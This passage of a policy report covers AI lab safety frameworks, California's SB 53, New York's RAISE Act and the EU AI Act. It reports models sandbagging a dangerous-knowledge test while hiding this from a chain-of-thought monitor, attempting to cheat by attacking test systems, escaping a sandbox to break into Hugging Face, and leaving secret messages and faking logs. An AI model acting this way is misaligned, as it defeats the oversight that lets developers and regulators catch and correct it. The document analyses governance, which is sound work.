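Astra also exposed a weakness in the testing step. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so on purpose. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. Astra was following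 instructions, so the result shows an ability rather than a tendency. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this secretly. Such a model could score below a threshold it had crossed, and the company would then not apply the safeguards.

Critics had already objected that the framework leaves too much to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI must decide that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not state how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch) called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework does not bind the company to any particular safety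 practice. The decision on Astra rested on an internal report on the safeguards, and the public has only a summary of it.

### The theory of management-based regulation

Regulators in other industries let companies write their own safety plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, sets out the theory. A government can regulate a company's actions by prescribing measures, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can regulate the results by setting a target, such as a limit on emissions, and letting the company choose how to meet it. Or it can regulate the company's planning by requiring it to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, which is management-based regulation. American seafood processors, for example, must identify the points at which food could become unsafe, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records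 that inspectors can read.

A law that prescribed measures might require every frontier developer to encrypt its model weights and install a specific type of misuse filter. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but the filter might be obsolete within a year. A law that prescribed outcomes might punish a developer whose model helped someone kill thousands of people. The developer could choose the best safeguards, but the regulator would learn that they were inadequate only after the deaths. Framework-based regulation avoids both problems by regulating the planning. It requires a company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

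Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to suit industries where companies differ too much for one set of measures and where the government cannot easily measure results. Results are clearly hard to measure when the concern is catastrophes that have not happened yet. Differences between companies are a weaker reason, because there are few frontier developers and they use similar methods. But those methods change so quickly that a fixed set of measures would soon stop suiting them, and the developers know more about them than any official does.

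The theory also predicts that such a system can fail when safety costs a company more than it gains. The company may write a plan to satisfy the regulator and then ignore it, or write one too vague to break. A government that lacked the expertise to prescribe measures may also be unable to recognise a bad plan. Coglianese and Lazer therefore do not think that a duty to plan removes the need for records, inspections and enforcement.

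There is some evidence that compulsory planning can work. Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants after 14 states introduced planning rules for toxic chemicals, and found that plants under these rules cut their releases more than other plants did. Bennear could check this because the plants also had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which makes management-based regulation attractive for frontier models but also makes it hard to tell whether the regulation is working.

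### From voluntary policies to legal duty

Companies began writing safety frameworks without any legal obligation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments had no penalties, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

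Legislators then built on what the companies had written. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it, while signatories to the European Union's code of practice agree to give theirs to regulators. Companies have responded by writing additional documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the California and European rules, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents let a company promise more than the law requires, but regulators may be unable to enforce those additional promises.

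### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks in December 2025. They marked each company on 65 weighted criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 marks.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had already promised on each criterion. The table gives the same comparison for the four parts of the assessment.

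| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, although closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them.

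The scores measure what a company has committed to in writing, not how safe it is, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The marking involved judgement, and the benchmark, which is demanding for such a young industry, came from earlier work led by one of the study's authors. But the study does show that the frameworks contain little an outsider could use to prove that a company had broken its word. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so a company that never took the step would not have broken its commitment.

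### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, one of the clearest commitments in the industry. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

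Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on, because the most careful developer would fall behind and lose its influence while less careful ones set the pace. This argument is serious, and a company is right to withdraw a promise it knows it would not keep.

The new commitment is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the most reason to cut corners. If every developer applies the same reasoning, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that companies could collectively lower standards by measuring risk against their competitors. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's,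 and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's reasoning is also an argument for legislation. A company that pauses voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage, whereas a law can also bind its domestic competitors, though not necessarily foreign ones.

### Revisions that companies do not announce

The end of the pledge made headlines, but many smaller changes do not. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how many a reader could learn about from the companies themselves. Zhu collected the public versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, when a commitment applied, who had to act, or how firmly the company had bound itself. Zhu then checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement identified the change:

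silent revision rate = (unannounced changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

A change counted as partly announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without explaining what had happened to it. Companies published some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The silent revision rate was therefore 64% counting both partly announced and unmentioned changes, or 30% counting only unmentioned ones. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

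Excluding entirely new commitments, 75% of the material changes to the frameworks weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Some of the cuts to these frameworks are easy to miss. OpenAI's first framework promised to continue enabling research and access by outsiders and governments. The 2025 version kept only a clause on outside evaluation that the company could apply at its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but removed the figure in a revision it described as sharpening its thresholds.

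Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework contained 86 material changes. It added 26 commitments, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. The company explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but its explanation omitted 27 of the changes, including the loss of a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, which was the largest revision.

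These figures are less precise than they look. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or partly announced. In a sample where Zhu's final coding gave a silent revision rate of 58%, two other Claude models gave 52% and 55%. The finding that most changes weakened commitments was more reliable. An unannounced change doesn't prove concealment, since changelog writers may describe only the changes they thought important. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

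### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold themselves to a standard even when it means giving up a planned release. In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the new model sometimes did things in internal tests that it was not authorised to do.

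OpenAI had treated this as an essential safeguard for the earlier model. *Path to Astra* describes a test that gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had used this kind of evidence to justify one release, so it was consistent to hold back a model that fell short.

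OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the framework caused the delay, because OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. No outside body ordered the delay, and OpenAI would not need outside approval to end it. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for major deployments, so the framework does not require it to show anyone the results that kept the model off the market.

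## California's and New York's disclosure laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about certain serious incidents. This made some of their voluntary practices mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, the first American law of its kind, in September 2025. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws let companies keep their weights secret, and neither requires them to hire an outside auditor or reach a particular level of safety.

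### Which companies SB 53 covers

The act defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one that it intends to take past that figure. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts fine-tuning and other later training by the developer toward the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule of thumb for pre-training gives only a minimum.

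| Provision | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
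| Civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules | No | Yes |

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the act. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, which a well-funded start-up with few customers could afford. The start-up would have to report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

The act treats open and closed models the same. "Deploying" a model includes letting other people copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that sells access. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so it would fall outside the act even if DeepSeek were a Californian company.

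### What a large developer must publish

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
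- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its own staff follow these procedures;
- managing the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. This would end the practice of revising a framework without any explanation, but the act does not require the itemised list of changes that Zhu proposes. A company could justify a long revision in general terms and leave readers to find the individual cuts.

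These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The casualty and damage thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

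The definition leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too. This partly avoids the shifting baseline that Tse and colleagues noticed.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report mainly covers the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If it used no outside evaluators, it can comply by saying so. A system card with the required information is enough.

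Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. The act gives officials no procedure for checking redactions, although the Attorney General could presumably seek the full version in an investigation.

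The act also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

### What companies must tell the state

Some of the most useful information that developers must disclose never reaches the public. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Outsiders could not learn this from published weights. But the office receives only the developer's summary, without the assessment or the model, and the act gives it no power to inspect the developer to verify the summary.

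Frontier developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
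2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's strongest model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. This is a strange threshold, because a report would be most useful while officials could still look for the thieves.

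Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report that combines the incidents it has reviewed and removes identifying details. The public will therefore learn how often incidents are reported but not which companies had them. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

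The act's whistleblower chapter gives the state another way to learn what a company has not disclosed. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information is correct. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

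Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused.

However, "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new chapter does not protect disclosures to journalists.

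If a large developer breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a profitable release. The act does not specify how to count violations in a long-running breach, and a court might allow several. The company would also face the publicity of a lawsuit and might have to hand over internal documents, which could worry it more than the fine.

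### What disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to keep a way to shut the models down, and to undergo an annual outside audit.

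OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. In his veto message, Newsom also complained that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He nonetheless accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

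Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report drew on historical cases and simulations and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which would use the companies' expertise while giving others enough evidence to check the companies' claims. SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put the recommendations into law.

The new bill did not resolve Newsom's complaint about the focus on large models. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold, although the legislature acknowledged in the opening findings that smaller models might become dangerous later. The bill's main response is to have the state's Department of Technology recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

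SB 53 also became weaker in some respects as it moved through the legislature. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show four changes:

- An earlier version would have required an outside audit every year from 2030. The Assembly committee explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the requirement altogether.
- Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final act requires them to describe how they "approach" testing and the other subjects.
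- The Attorney General could have updated the definition of the models covered. The Department of Technology may only recommend updates.
- Whistleblower protection for employees in general became protection for covered employees.

Other amendments strengthened the bill. They extended incident reporting and the whistleblower rules to developers below the revenue line, and added the quarterly summaries of internal use. But losing the audits weakened the bill more than these additions strengthened it, because verification was half of what the experts had advised. Under the final act, the state relies mostly on companies' own submissions and on whistleblowers to verify companies' claims.

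### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes the bill as requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court could have found a company liable for an unsafe release even if the company had kept all its promises.

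Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments became law in March 2026 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. *The new frontier*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they brought the act "neatly into alignment" with SB 53. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as "minor but meaningful".

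| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Registration | None | Large developers register with the office |
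| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No |

New York's new office may turn out to be the most important difference. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know their business better than it does. California's emergency office mainly prepares for disasters. Registration also gives New York a list of the companies that must report to it, whereas in California a company works out for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations and may never tell anyone that it has.

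New York's shorter deadline is a limited improvement. Reporting within 72 hours is better than California's 15 days if an attack is still going on, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition of an incident. New York has adopted largely the same scope as California, so its law will miss similar events.

Illinois passed a related law in 2026 that also requires audits. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three states' laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It adds that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments. This is the standard argument for management-based regulation, and it depends on the commitments being worth enforcing.

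### The July break-in and the emergency office

The emergency office, Cal OES, set up an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Nobody outside the government can tell how much companies have submitted, because the submissions are confidential and the state's first annual report is not due until January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies had certainly published frameworks and system cards, so her doubt is more reasonable about the confidential half of the law. Even as chair of the responsible committee, she apparently did not know whether that half was working.

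The hearing was about OpenAI. In July, models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack anyway.

The state would have good reason to reach this conclusion about most of the definition, because nobody was killed or injured and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining part is deception of the developer. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

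Outside investigators reported later in August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The state could reply that the episode did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the act has no test for this. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local only that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state may well be right, but it has not published reasoning that would let companies or the public predict its next decision.

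Wiener told KQED soon after the disclosure that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has a good argument, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The requirement would have applied even if no one had been harmed, though people could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

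Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack, but it is unclear whether he is relying on SB 53 or on other laws. SB 53 could apply even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, because the company still had to follow its own framework and avoid misleading the public about it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company had not supported the act until after Newsom signed it. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, welcomed the request because many policymakers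 still find it strange that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The proposal would fix only part of the problem. The wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* requires monitoring, so a company could comply by watching its model attack someone and telling nobody. The definition of what companies must report would also have to change. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was doubtful that legislators had time to act.

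The gap was still listed as unfinished work in November, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Compulsory disclosure is meant to help policymakers decide when to act, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They think California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years.

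The guide recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that do AI research without people. The guide supports SB 53, but some of its writers are close to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 expert report and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at California's emergency office. These ties make their criticism of the incident rules more credible and their view that the basic design is sound somewhat less credible.

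The July case is especially a problem for the evidence argument. If SB 53 is mainly meant to help the state learn about new dangers, it should at least have produced a report when an AI system attacked another company. Officials instead learned about the attack from a voluntary announcement.

### Can a company comply by promising little?

Critics object that SB 53 holds companies to whatever standards they choose. The Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to use more of the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a company can get out of a promise by updating its policy.

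Supporters reply that the law makes companies' promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework faced embarrassment at worst, but now the Attorney General can sue it. A company cannot avoid this by publishing an empty framework, because the framework must address all ten subjects, and a large developer that fails to publish a compliant one can be fined.

The first public test of this reply came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or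 sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

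The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because explaining a standard on release day comes close to choosing it after seeing the results. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. The good-faith defence in SB 53 applies to misleading statements, not to a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was correct. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should treat a safety framework the same way.

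The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public, so the reply is still mostly theoretical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Both sides are partly right. The act gives companies a good reason not to lie about a test or openly ignore a clear rule, and the whistleblower chapter makes it more likely that someone will report them if they do. But the act gives them no legal reason to write clear rules, and a company that writes precise rules takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. Because OpenAI has a separate framework for legal compliance, promises that appear only in its Preparedness Framework may be unenforceable,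 but misleading statements about them would still be illegal.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards. This would address the objection, because a company could no longer lower its obligations by editing its own document. The agency would need officials who could judge which practices are good.

More simply, California's Attorney General could use the existing act to publish a decision on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. Even if the decision cleared OpenAI, every developer would learn how the state interprets unclear promises.

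## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand much more information about a frontier model than the public sees. The act, passed in 2024, has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine the company. Unlike California, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, the AI Act makes them publish only a summary of their training material, but it lets officials examine the weights.

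### What every provider must do

The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name, even if the model is free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The stricter rules begin at a hundred times as much computation, so the basic duties apply to many models that are far from the frontier.

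The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their rights;
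- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 53 of the AI Act lets a provider protect its trade secrets when it informs the companies that build on its model. The article makes no such exception for the documentation the provider must give the AI Office, but officials must keep what they receive confidential.

Providers have a later deadline, 2 August 2027, for models that were on the market before the duties began, according to EUbusiness.

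### Models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and could spread widely as other companies build on them. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

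The law presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). The provider may contest the classification, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

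The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission could designate a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which falls just short of the threshold, but it would first have to judge what the model can do.

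*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of these models. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it depends on, with adequate cybersecurity.

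### What the open-source exemption lifts

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, which are to prepare technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. Under Article 54, open-source providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the content used for training, and cooperate with the authorities.

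To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires permission above a certain number of users, so Meta's Llama 3.2 licence would fail.

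These conditions are still looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because they do not require the training code or a full description of the data. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the provider respected copyright. Open-source providers therefore still have to publish the summary.

The exemption ends entirely if a model poses systemic risk.

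| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

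Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* gives the principle behind the last column. If a model presents systemic risk, its transparency and open licence are not enough to excuse the provider.

The Act therefore lets openness replace some paperwork but not oversight. A company that has downloaded a model can study its abilities directly, so it needs the provider's description less, but it cannot judge the provider's conduct from the weights.

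An advocate of openness could argue that incident reporting works poorly for open models, because a provider that cannot see how people use its model may never hear of an incident. This is a real difficulty, but if the law exempted open models above the threshold, a company could avoid its most serious duties by releasing a dangerous model openly.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves many details open, such as how much testing is enough. The Commission had independent experts draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to fill them in. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties. Under Article 55, a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

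The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and it turns the companies' own practice of writing safety frameworks into a commitment to a regulator. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation as a category, so a signatory may have to consider risks that its own framework would leave out.

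For each risk, the company defines levels of danger, decides which are acceptable and explains why. It gives the AI Office the framework without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and reviews it at least once a year. The company chooses the limits, as it does in California, but EU officials can read its full reasoning and tell the company if they find it inadequate.

The company also sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the company's case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it includes any reports from outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. This avoids the licensing system that Howard feared, but it means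 a model can reach millions of people before an official has read the case for releasing it.

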